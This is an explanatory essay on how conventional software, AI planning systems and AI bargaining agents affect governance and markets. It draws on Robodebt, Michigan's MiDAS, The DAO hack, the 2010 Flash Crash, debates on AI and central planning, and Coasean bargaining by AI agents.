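Suppose an AI system guards Olson's village for free. The possible harvest is still 140 sacks, and the ruler, who still has soldiers, still takes half of the 70 sacks the farmers actually grow. The farmers keep 35 sacks, as before. The ruler also gets 35 but no longer spends 5 of them on guards. The ruler therefore receives the whole benefit of the AI system, even though it now does the useful work the ruler used to provide.

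An early *lugal* could not easily have forced the heads of the kin groups to send tribute, and they would have had less reason to send it if software had shared out the water and settled disputes between villages. But a government that depends on consent at first may not always do so. Historians have found that by about 2000 BCE assemblies in Iraq were losing their role and slavery was becoming more important. A government's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether its present rulers would give way to a machine that did their work better.

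Cutting off a ruler's income may not remove the ruler either. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation that stopped Congolese rebels from taxing villages but left them able to attack. The rebels began to plunder the people they had been taxing, as Olson's argument predicts for bandits with no future income to protect.

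## Institutions run by conventional software, 1999 to 2023

Olson's settled ruler and the Congolese militias needed people to guard villages and collect taxes, who could refuse orders, take bribes or make exceptions. Conventional software, which follows instructions programmers wrote in advance, can do some of their work without doing any of these things. By the 2010s it was calculating welfare debts, holding investors' money and trading shares. It made some government work faster and more honest, but it also applied bad rules to hundreds of thousands of people. How long a bad rule lasted depended largely on whether the people it harmed had any power over the people who ran the software.

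### Code as law

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* that software regulates people much as law does. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) gives the example of an adults-only website. A driving licence proves its holder's age, but it also reveals their name and address. A website could accept a certificate that confirms only that the visitor is an adult, or demand one that reveals everything on the licence. Both would enforce the same age limit, but the programmers who choose between them decide how much privacy visitors have.

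Legislators often have no part in writing the rules built into software. Lessig (1999), in *The Code Is the Law*, called these rules "West Coast Code", to distinguish them from the laws that Congress writes, and asked whether the people who wrote them would make them public. He thought that people would still be regulated if the government stayed out, because companies would then write the rules alone.

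Code also differs from law because it can make a rule impossible to break. A driver can break the speed limit to get someone to hospital and explain this to a judge afterwards, but not if software limits the car's speed. Kaushik Basu argued that a law changes behaviour only if officials have reason to enforce it. When software enforces a rule, no official has to act in each case, but somebody still has to keep the software running and could change it or switch it off.

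### From the counter to the computer system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over decisions about student grants in the Netherlands. Officials once had great freedom in awarding them. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department sometimes refused students he saw arriving by car. By the early 1980s a computer proposed each decision and an official accepted or rejected it. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff only typed in students' forms and the computer decided. Later, students began to enter the information themselves, and the remaining staff mostly designed systems, answered questions or handled complaints.

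Cameras and a central computer also replaced most of the human judgment in speeding fines. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and then a judge could consider excuses. Under the old rules, a driver who could show that a road sign was missing might pay less, but the new law did not allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis thought discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems. A designer who turns a vague phrase into a formula decides what it means for everyone at once. The designers of the student-grant system did this with the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision rules, parliament to check them, and "hardship clauses" to let people raise circumstances that the form didn't cover.

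### What automation improved

Bovens and Zouridis also saw the attraction of using software instead of officials who might look out of the window to see who had come by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that officials' decisions followed the law much more closely when software fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

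Stronger evidence comes from India, where a public programme pays villagers for work such as digging ponds. Local officials used to receive the money in advance, and some claimed wages for households that did not exist. In an experiment in Bihar, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a system that released money only after officials had entered the details of the work and wages due. They reported in 2020 that spending fell by 24 percent while villagers worked no less. They also found that the personal wealth of the programme's officials fell by 10 percent, but that workers waited longer for their pay.

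Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that electronic payments could also be faster. In an experiment covering 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh, they compared areas with and without cards that identified people by their fingerprints. Wages arrived sooner where people had the cards, and less money went missing. They later tested fingerprint checks at shops that sold subsidised food in Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not registered an identity number lost about a tenth of their benefits. Software can prevent officials from claiming wages for workers who don't exist, but strict checks can also deny benefits to people who are entitled to them.

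### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid social security. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a year. The software divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This works for someone with steady pay, but a student who worked full time before starting a course would seem to have underreported their earnings while on benefits.

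The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the case of Deanna Amato, who worked in a café and began full-time study in February 2012. The café paid her $24,811 (in Australian dollars) that tax year, an average of $949.05 a fortnight. The welfare department assumed that she had earned this average in each of seven fortnights, and concluded that it had overpaid her by $2,924.28. That was more than the $2,882.20 it had paid her for the whole period, because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received nothing. Her actual pay records showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 in two others.

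Officials did handle Amato's case, but they had instructions to treat the average as accurate enough if they tried twice to phone her and failed. The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87, and she learned why from her accountant four months later. When she complained, an official checked the calculation and removed the extra fortnight but kept the averaging. After she sued, the department asked her employer and her bank for records and received them within two weeks.

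Murphy (2021), the judge who approved a later settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. A tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by May 2017. The government did not change the system or appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. Legal experts had also explained the error three years before the system ended, according to Carney (2019).

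Amato's lawsuit led the government to concede in November 2019, shortly before the trial, and then to cancel the debts and promise refunds. The government later agreed to pay $112 million to settle a class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a further settlement of $548.5 million and a total cost of more than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the two settlements and the cancelled debts.

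The software was only partly to blame for Robodebt. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* argues that people decided on the scheme and that automated data-matching made it possible. An official with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but automation allowed it to affect 433,000 people.

### MiDAS

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which checked claims for unemployment benefits. It issued fraud findings without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, some of them on cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. People found to have committed fraud could have to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

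One cause was again averaging. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker appears to have been earning while claiming to be unemployed. In one group of cases that staff had also handled, this method accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

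The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 findings had reversed 93 percent. These error rates apply only to findings of fraud. Most of the people cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was evidently better at detecting overpayments than at identifying intent. The investigators seem to have reduced errors, although their cases may have been different from the start, and almost half of their findings were still wrong.

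People had 30 days to contest a finding, but many never received notice of it, according to Michigan Public (2016). Only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total, were appealed. The state's Auditor General found that judges had upheld 8 percent of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency stopped computer-only findings in August 2015 and, after pressure from a congressman and others, agreed to refund more than $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages.

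The agency later made the opposite error, paying claims it should have rejected, which shows that making fewer accusations is not enough to make a system accurate. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022.

### The DAO

In Australia and Michigan, courts could overrule the software. The founders of The DAO, an investment fund launched in April 2016, wanted code to replace a contract. The fund was a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record of payments in a currency called ether. Thousands of people sent the fund ether worth about $150 million in return for votes on how to invest it. Under the fund's terms, the code was the agreement and overrode any description of it in words.

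Members could withdraw their share, but the program sent the ether before it reduced the member's recorded balance. Suppose someone with 100 ether in the fund writes a program that receives the 100 and immediately requests it again. The recorded balance is still 100, so the fund pays again, and 30 requests bring in 3,000 ether. On 17 June someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. A person claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the code allowed the withdrawals and that the ether was therefore rightfully theirs. A court could have considered what the members had meant to agree to, but the fund's terms did not provide for that.

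A built-in delay stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write software that would move the ether to an account from which members could reclaim it, but they could not force anyone to install the software. In an informal poll weighted by ether held, about 87 percent of the votes favoured the change, although the voters held only about 5 percent of all ether. Most of the network adopted the software on 20 July. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite a settled record, and kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic.

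The reversal worked because a shared record of payments is a convention. Ether is worth little on a version of the record that nobody else uses, so each user had reason to choose the version they expected others to use. The DAO's members got their money back through the kind of agreement between people that the code was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Staff of two US regulators traced the fall to a fund manager who was selling 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the share prices of large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion. The manager's program sold contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

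High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That day, fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds. If such resales raised the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would sell 18,000 a minute instead of 9,000, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

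The futures exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. On the stock exchanges, a few shares had sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The cause remains in dispute. The futures exchange denied that the selling program was to blame, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

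Regulators soon introduced a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced it with price limits that follow recent trading. They also revised an older rule so that the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 of them, and traders struggled to value some funds while the shares those funds held were not trading. Pauses also don't help with slower failures, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

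### Who could stop the software

| | Who could notice | Who could object | Who could override it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Claimants, tribunal members, scholars | Each claimant, often needing old payslips | The government or a court | More than four years |
| MiDAS | Claimants who received notice, appeal judges | Each claimant, within 30 days | The agency or a court | 22 months to end computer-only findings |
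| The DAO | Anyone watching the public record | Anyone who used Ethereum | The people running its computers | 33 days |
| Flash Crash | Every trader | Traders, through their exchanges | The exchanges | Seconds to pause, hours to cancel trades |

People noticed Robodebt's error early, and by the end of 2016 the public was criticising the scheme heavily, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). But claimants lacked the power to do anything about it. An exchange that let absurd trades stand would lose customers, and Ethereum was worth nothing without its users, but people on benefits could not switch to another welfare office. Each also received the debt letter privately and might think the mistake was their own. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, they had no shared announcement that this counted as a wrong until the government conceded Amato's case.

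The futures exchange's five-second pause shows that an override can be automatic if the warning sign is easy to measure. Michigan had such a sign in the share of appealed fraud findings that judges rejected. Its agency could have programmed MiDAS to stop issuing findings once that share reached, say, half, which would have brought in a human long before the full review. But an agency that collects penalties has little reason to write such a rule.

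Ethereum's minority saw that the power to override also has a drawback. People who can return stolen ether can also take ether from its rightful owner, which makes the record a less credible commitment. Courts have the same power over property, but they have to give reasons, and the loser can usually appeal. Ethereum's users had an informal poll and the option of leaving.

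## Whether AI makes central planning workable, 1993 to 2026

Michigan's software applied one set of rules to one kind of claim, but a planning computer would have to decide what a whole economy makes. In 1993 the economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued that computers had become fast enough to do this. AI has since revived the older question of whether planners could obtain the knowledge they need. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) notes that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has asked whether AI undermines the strongest argument against a planned economy. AI has so far undermined part of that argument, by making it easier for a firm's head office to learn what its branches know. But a government planning a whole country would also need honest reports and a way to find out what people would buy.

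### How long a plan takes to compute

Cottrell and Cockshott used an estimate of about 10 million products in the Soviet economy. To supply more bread, planners need more flour and ovens, and making ovens takes steel, so each product adds an equation to the calculation. Cottrell and Cockshott compared three ways of solving the equations on a fast computer of the mid-1980s.

| Method | Steps for *n* products | Time for 10 million products |
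|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | *n*³ | 1.5 million years |
| 20 rounds of approximation | 20*n*² | 3 years |
| 20 rounds, using only each product's 100 or so direct inputs | 2,000*n* | 17 minutes |

The last method is quick because most products need few others. A computer working out the inputs for bread can skip ball bearings.

Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* had already tested a related program on invented economies. The program moved stocks of materials between industries to bring output close to a target, and treated shortfalls as more serious than surpluses. On a slow computer, it balanced about 3,700 industries in just over five minutes, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries.

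The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) gives a far longer estimate, because it deals with Kantorovich's problem of finding the best plan. With the best general methods, the work grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities the planners have to choose. Commercial software could handle about 12 million quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. Soviet industry made about 12 million kinds of product, but planners also have to decide where each one goes. With 1,000 locations, they would have to choose 12 billion quantities. A problem 1,000 times as large takes 1,000^3.5 times as long, which is about 30 billion seconds, or roughly 1,000 years.

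A computer 1,000 times faster would still need a year. Because the work grows so steeply with the number of quantities, that speedup would let planners handle only about seven times as many in the same time. Shalizi also thought it might take a decade of progress to reach the one-second figure, so his estimate already mostly allowed for the improvement in computers since 2012. Better algorithms may help more than faster computers. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

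Shalizi's formula covers every problem of this type, and a real economy might be an easier case, so the 1,000 years is better evidence of how quickly the problem grows than of when someone might solve it. Planning each part of the economy separately is a difficult shortcut, because nearly every industry uses labour, and hiring more people in one leaves fewer for the others. If each part had its own computer that ignored these effects, it would behave much like a firm, and the computers would need something like prices to account for their effects on each other.

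When readers said that Cockshott had already shown planning to be feasible, Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott had solved a different problem. In the workshop that makes tables and chairs, anyone can work out that 20 tables and 60 chairs use 100 planks and 80 hours. The hard part is finding that this is the best mix. The criticism is slightly unfair to Cockshott's program, which does share out limited stocks, but it needs a target for every product and allows only one way of making each. Cottrell and Cockshott later proposed letting shoppers set the targets, with planners making more of whatever sold for more than the labour it contained. That would help, but it means keeping a market for consumer goods.

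Planners would also have to decide what counts as best. The workshop's planner valued a table at 3 and a chair at 2, and a national planner would need such a value for every good in every place. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials or software would have to fill in billions of details, which determine who gets what. A firm avoids most of this problem because it can compare products by the profit they bring.

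*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. In the final trials, the planner scored 0.11 and the market 0.31, where lower is better. But the test favoured the planner, which had information on the inputs each sector needed. The market's firms did not use this information, and in a typical run about 41 percent of sectors had no firm at all. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show planning to be better.

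### Who should own the ovens

Faster computers do not answer Hayek's objection that planners lack local knowledge. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection too. Their model is about who should own things when people's effort depends on ownership.

Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Later they all bargain over the income. A manager who owns her ovens can go on baking if the talks fail, so she can expect a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. Two numbers describe what is at stake:

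- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters runs both cafés' assets together instead of one café's alone. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value that she could get with her own café but without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

The model divides the income by the Shapley value, a standard rule that gives each party the average amount they would add if the three arrived in random order. Half the time a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. One time in six she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. One time in three she arrives last, and what she adds is then the same whoever owns the ovens, so this case does not affect the comparison.

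The value of a little extra effort in one café, working with headquarters, is set at 1 here. If headquarters owns all the ovens, the manager can produce nothing alone, and her reward for the effort is λ/6. If she owns her ovens, her reward is 1/6 + α/2. Headquarters' ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything as when it doesn't, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better.

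This assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager's knowledge, which Hayek denied. If only the manager knows her customers, her ovens are useless to anyone else. When she works with headquarters but the other manager is absent, the other café's ovens add nothing. Her reward under central ownership therefore falls from λ/6 to 1/6, which is less than 1/6 + α/2 if she can produce anything alone. So when knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers should own the ovens. The table gives a manager's reward when λ is 1.8 and α is 0.2.

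| | Only the manager has the local knowledge | Headquarters can acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters owns the ovens** | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| **Managers own the ovens** | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is moving firms from the left column to the right. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but software can now find this in the sales records. AI systems can also learn from recordings of skilled people at work, even if those people cannot explain what they do.

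### How much headquarters can handle

Having the information is of little use if headquarters has no time to consider it. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can deal with only *K* of them. The reward for working with headquarters now has a weight of *s* = (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)), which is 1/6 when *N* is 2. Under central ownership, only *K* managers receive this reward, so together they get *K*λ*s*. If the managers own their cafés, they get *N*(*s* + α/2). Central ownership is better if

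λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold falls as headquarters can handle more of them.

| Cafés headquarters can handle | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 2.07 |
| 7 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

If λ is 1.8, central ownership is sure to be better once headquarters can handle seven cafés. Below seven, it may still be better, depending on headquarters' own investment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, since language models can read hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in much larger collections.

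The formula is less encouraging for national planners than for café chains. When *N* is large, the threshold is close to (*N*/*K*)(1 + α). With the same values of λ and α, headquarters must be able to handle about two-thirds of all assets, whether there are ten or ten million. If planning them together resembles Shalizi's problem, the work grows much faster than the number of assets. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that λ is the same for every combination of assets, and they do not measure λ or α in real firms, so their model shows the direction of the effect AI could have but not its size.

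### Evidence from shops

Their best examples come from retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its head office in Arkansas, where managers decided what each store would stock and how much of it. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent.

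These figures fit the model, but most of the change came before modern AI, and cheaper transport and imports may also have favoured large chains. Walmart is weak evidence that a whole country could be planned. It buys goods at market prices, and if it stocks the wrong ones, its customers can shop elsewhere. A planner who ran everything would lose these outside checks, as Mises pointed out when discussing large firms.

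Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit, and some of the model's choices were comically bad. The model was several generations behind those of late 2026, so its failure is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

### Whether AI would help the managers more

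Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge could just as well move from the center to local decision-makers. A restaurant chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supplies, while many local decisions follow the company's manual. If AI made an independent restaurant owner as good at forecasting demand as headquarters is, she would need the chain less. Platforms such as Shopify already let small sellers use sophisticated tools for payments and deliveries while making their own business decisions.

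In the model, this means AI raises α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the threshold for ten cafés would be 1.86 even if headquarters could handle all of them, so a λ of 1.8 would no longer be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outward, but expect control to be centralized where assets depend heavily on each other. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured them together. Goldfarb seems more likely to be right about restaurants, which can mostly run separately, than about an electricity grid.

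Access to AI matters too. In Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu worried that Google and Microsoft would control the technology and that much of humanity might get its information from the same model. Goldfarb expected AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones had. By late 2026 several companies offered leading models, and the best downloadable ones were only months behind. That supports Goldfarb on access to models, but a small shop with a good model still lacks data such as Walmart's sales records.

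### Knowledge that AI may not be able to collect

In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed some human advantages that could keep decisions local. They thought people were still more reliable at tasks such as folding laundry, better at reading faces and voices, and better at handling rare situations, but that these advantages could shrink as AI systems gathered more data and learned more from a few examples. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, which shows some progress in handling rare situations.

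Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the more ambitious claim that some knowledge will always escape AI. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She could not list the signs she noticed, and a system trained on records of such meetings would have only what someone chose to record. But the philosopher Michael Polanyi once said much the same about driving, and software learned to drive without anyone listing everything a driver notices. A system trained on video of thousands of loan meetings might not need a list either. This part of the argument depends on AI staying unable to learn what people can't put into words, and predictions that AI would stay bad at something have often been wrong.

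Cosmos Institute makes a better argument, that some knowledge does not exist until someone acts. In 1979 Sony launched the Walkman, a portable cassette player that could not record. The company's surveys had found no demand for one, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. People discovered that they wanted a Walkman partly because they could see one. A planner with perfect records of everything people had bought or said before 1979 would not have found that demand.

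The Walkman is an odd example to use against central control, since one of the heads of a large company overruled its staff to make it. A planned economy might lack a second company to try the idea if the first refuses. Cottrell and Cockshott suggested setting aside a fixed share of labour for experiments and letting two or more agencies choose the experiments, so that inventors would have more than one chance. This could work for many products, but it would still be hard to make the agencies admit their failures, because they would not be spending their own money.

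AI can discover things that nobody knew. APG notes that it is solving mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. But a computer can check a proof, whereas the only way to know for certain whether people want a new music player is to make some and try to sell them. Acemoglu similarly thinks that Hayek cared about creating information as well as processing it. AI might suggest better products, so that fewer would fail, but a planner would still have to let people refuse what it made.

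### False reports and slow signals

Soviet factory managers lied to planners to get easier targets. Economists have designed rules that reward honesty, so Shalizi goes too far in thinking there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. Suppose two factories want the same machine, which is worth 8 to one and 5 to the other. If the higher bidder gets it but pays the lower bid, neither gains by lying. The first factory pays 5 whether it bids 8 or 80, and bidding below 5 would lose it the machine. But the rule works only if the factories do not collude and the managers care about the money they spend. Hayek worried that managers would not care enough about money that belonged to the state.

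AI could instead check reports against electricity use, deliveries and camera footage. Zou (2025) warns in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that people would then game the measurements. A manager who wanted an easy target could waste capacity by leaving some machines switched off, and the sensor readings would still match the manager's report. If AI systems also ran the factories, the planner would depend on what those systems were trained to pursue.

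Accurate reports would not make the planner benevolent. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed about five million people in Ukraine in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. The café model does not rule out such a planner, because it measures only how much the parties produce together.

Distance is less of an obstacle to central planning than it was in Hayek's time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that signals cannot travel faster than light, so a rover on Mars has to make many decisions itself, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. But a signal can cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, which is fast enough for deciding how much bread to bake tomorrow. For most goods, collecting and checking the facts takes far longer than sending them.

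Easier communication could also make planning less necessary. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes a hypothetical coffee grower who has lost part of the harvest to frost and would accept less money from buyers she trusts. She cannot express this in a price, and explaining it to a hundred buyers would take too long. An AI agent could negotiate with all of them at once and make each a firm offer. If such bargains became easy enough, firms would have less reason to bring work under one management, and Coase's balance would shift towards smaller firms, the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict.

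## Markets in which AI agents trade and bargain, 2020 to 2026

An AI agent that can negotiate with a hundred coffee buyers at once could also bargain with a neighbour over noise. In 1960 Coase argued that private deals could settle many such disputes if bargaining cost nothing, and some writers expect AI agents to make it almost free. In trials up to late 2026, agents bought, sold and haggled for people, but they often took the first offer or fell for simple tricks. The deals depended on identifiable people or companies who could be held responsible for them. Even if bargaining becomes cheaper, people may still hide what a deal is worth to them, and sellers' software can learn to keep prices high.

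### A bargain over noise

Suppose a workshop's noise costs a neighbour 100, and the owner could stop it by spending 60 on quieter machines. Stopping it would make the two of them 40 better off in total. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase pointed out that they could agree to do this without a regulator. If the owner has the right to make noise, the neighbour can pay the owner 80 for quiet, and each gains 20. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the owner would pay at most 60 for permission to make noise, and the neighbour would refuse. The workshop goes quiet in both cases, and the law only determines who pays.

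If lawyers and meetings cost 50, however, a deal that gains 40 isn't worth making.

| | Bargaining costs 1 | Bargaining costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner has the right to make noise** | Neighbour pays for quiet | Noise continues |
| **Neighbour has the right to quiet** | Quiet | Quiet |

A ban on noise would then help these two. The same ban would do harm in the next street if noise there was worth 100 to its maker and cost the neighbours 60, and a regulator may not know which street a ban would help. Coase thought real bargaining had costs, and he wanted officials to compare the losses under each possible rule, including doing nothing. If AI agents can bargain at a cost of 1, the deal still leaves the two 39 better off, and officials don't need to know the figures.

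Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could bargain like this continuously and so replace much regulation. Parents of a child with asthma might tell their agent how much they mind diesel fumes. A delivery truck's agent would see a price for using their street, and would either pay it or choose another route. If the fumes cost the residents 3 in total and the detour costs the truck 4, its agent pays 3 and the truck drives through, which a ban would have prevented. If the detour costs 2, the truck takes it, though it would have driven through if the street were free to use.

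Agents could also make some rarely used markets workable. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give the example of deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people such as workers and employers. Each worker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. When the rejections stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Workers also gain nothing by lying about their preferences. US hospitals hire new doctors in roughly this way, but in most labour markets nobody wants to rank a thousand employers. An agent could work out the ranking from what its user says and does.

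### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

So far both neighbours have known the figures 60 and 100. Now suppose the neighbour bothered by the noise knows only that it is worth either 60 or 90 to the owner, with equal chances. An offer slightly above 60 succeeds half the time and gains the neighbour about 40 when it does, or about 20 on average. An offer slightly above 90 always succeeds but gains only about 10. The neighbour therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the noise continues even if negotiation is free and both could have gained from stopping it.

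A different procedure could fix this case, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure fixes every case. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for something, when either value might be the higher one. If both can walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile deal. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's, and they lose about 16 percent of the possible gains.

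The theorem would not apply if agents could prove to each other what their users really want. But users may prefer agents that bluff. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that people can give an agent any bargaining preferences they like, which they cannot do with a human lawyer. If a deal would gain the neighbours 40 in total and each chooses an agent that insists on 30, the talks fail.

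Bargaining gets harder as more people join. A developer might gain 100 from a building that costs nine neighbouring owners 5 each and a tenth owner 8. If all ten have to agree, each can hold out for most of the gain. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the entries into a single offer with the same payment for everyone. Krier says that exaggerating could only kill the deal, but it could also raise the payment, because the highest entry sets it. If the tenth owner honestly enters 8, the developer pays 80 in total. If they enter 9, the developer pays 90, which is still worth it, and the tenth owner gets 1 more. Fixing the payment in advance at, say, 7 would remove this temptation, but the tenth owner would then refuse and block a building that gains the developer 100 and costs the owners only 53.

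Krier would also tax owners on the price they claim, so that someone who demands $10 million to allow a building would pay tax on a $10 million property. This should discourage bluffing, but it requires an authority that can collect the tax, so the bargain is no longer purely private.

The starting rights matter even when bargaining is free. A neighbour with only 40 to spend cannot buy quiet from a workshop owner who wants 60 for it, but the same neighbour, given a right to quiet, would not sell it for less than 100. Whether the workshop makes noise then depends on who had the right first. Krier accepts this, and would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic decisions.

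When messages take almost no effort to send, they can also overwhelm the people who receive them. If 100 people want 20 jobs and a good letter takes an evening, each of them might apply for four. Each employer then reads about 20 letters, all from people keen enough to write. If agents write the letters, everyone applies for every job, and each employer gets 100 letters and can't tell from them who is keen. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to reintroduce friction deliberately, for instance by charging for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets its customers charge AI agents for reading their pages.

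### When agents buy the wrong things

Hayek's tin users could rely on the price because it reflected how much other people wanted tin. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens if agents do the buying and sometimes misjudge what their users want. Suppose 500 people prefer one brand of coffee, 500 prefer another, and agents buy the wrong brand one time in five. If the mistakes go both ways equally, each brand still sells 500 packets. Some people get the wrong coffee, but prices still reflect how much people want each brand. If the agents all favour the first brand, they make mistakes only for people who prefer the second, buying the wrong coffee for one in five of them. The first brand then sells 600 packets and the second 400, and the first may become more expensive although nobody wants it more than before.

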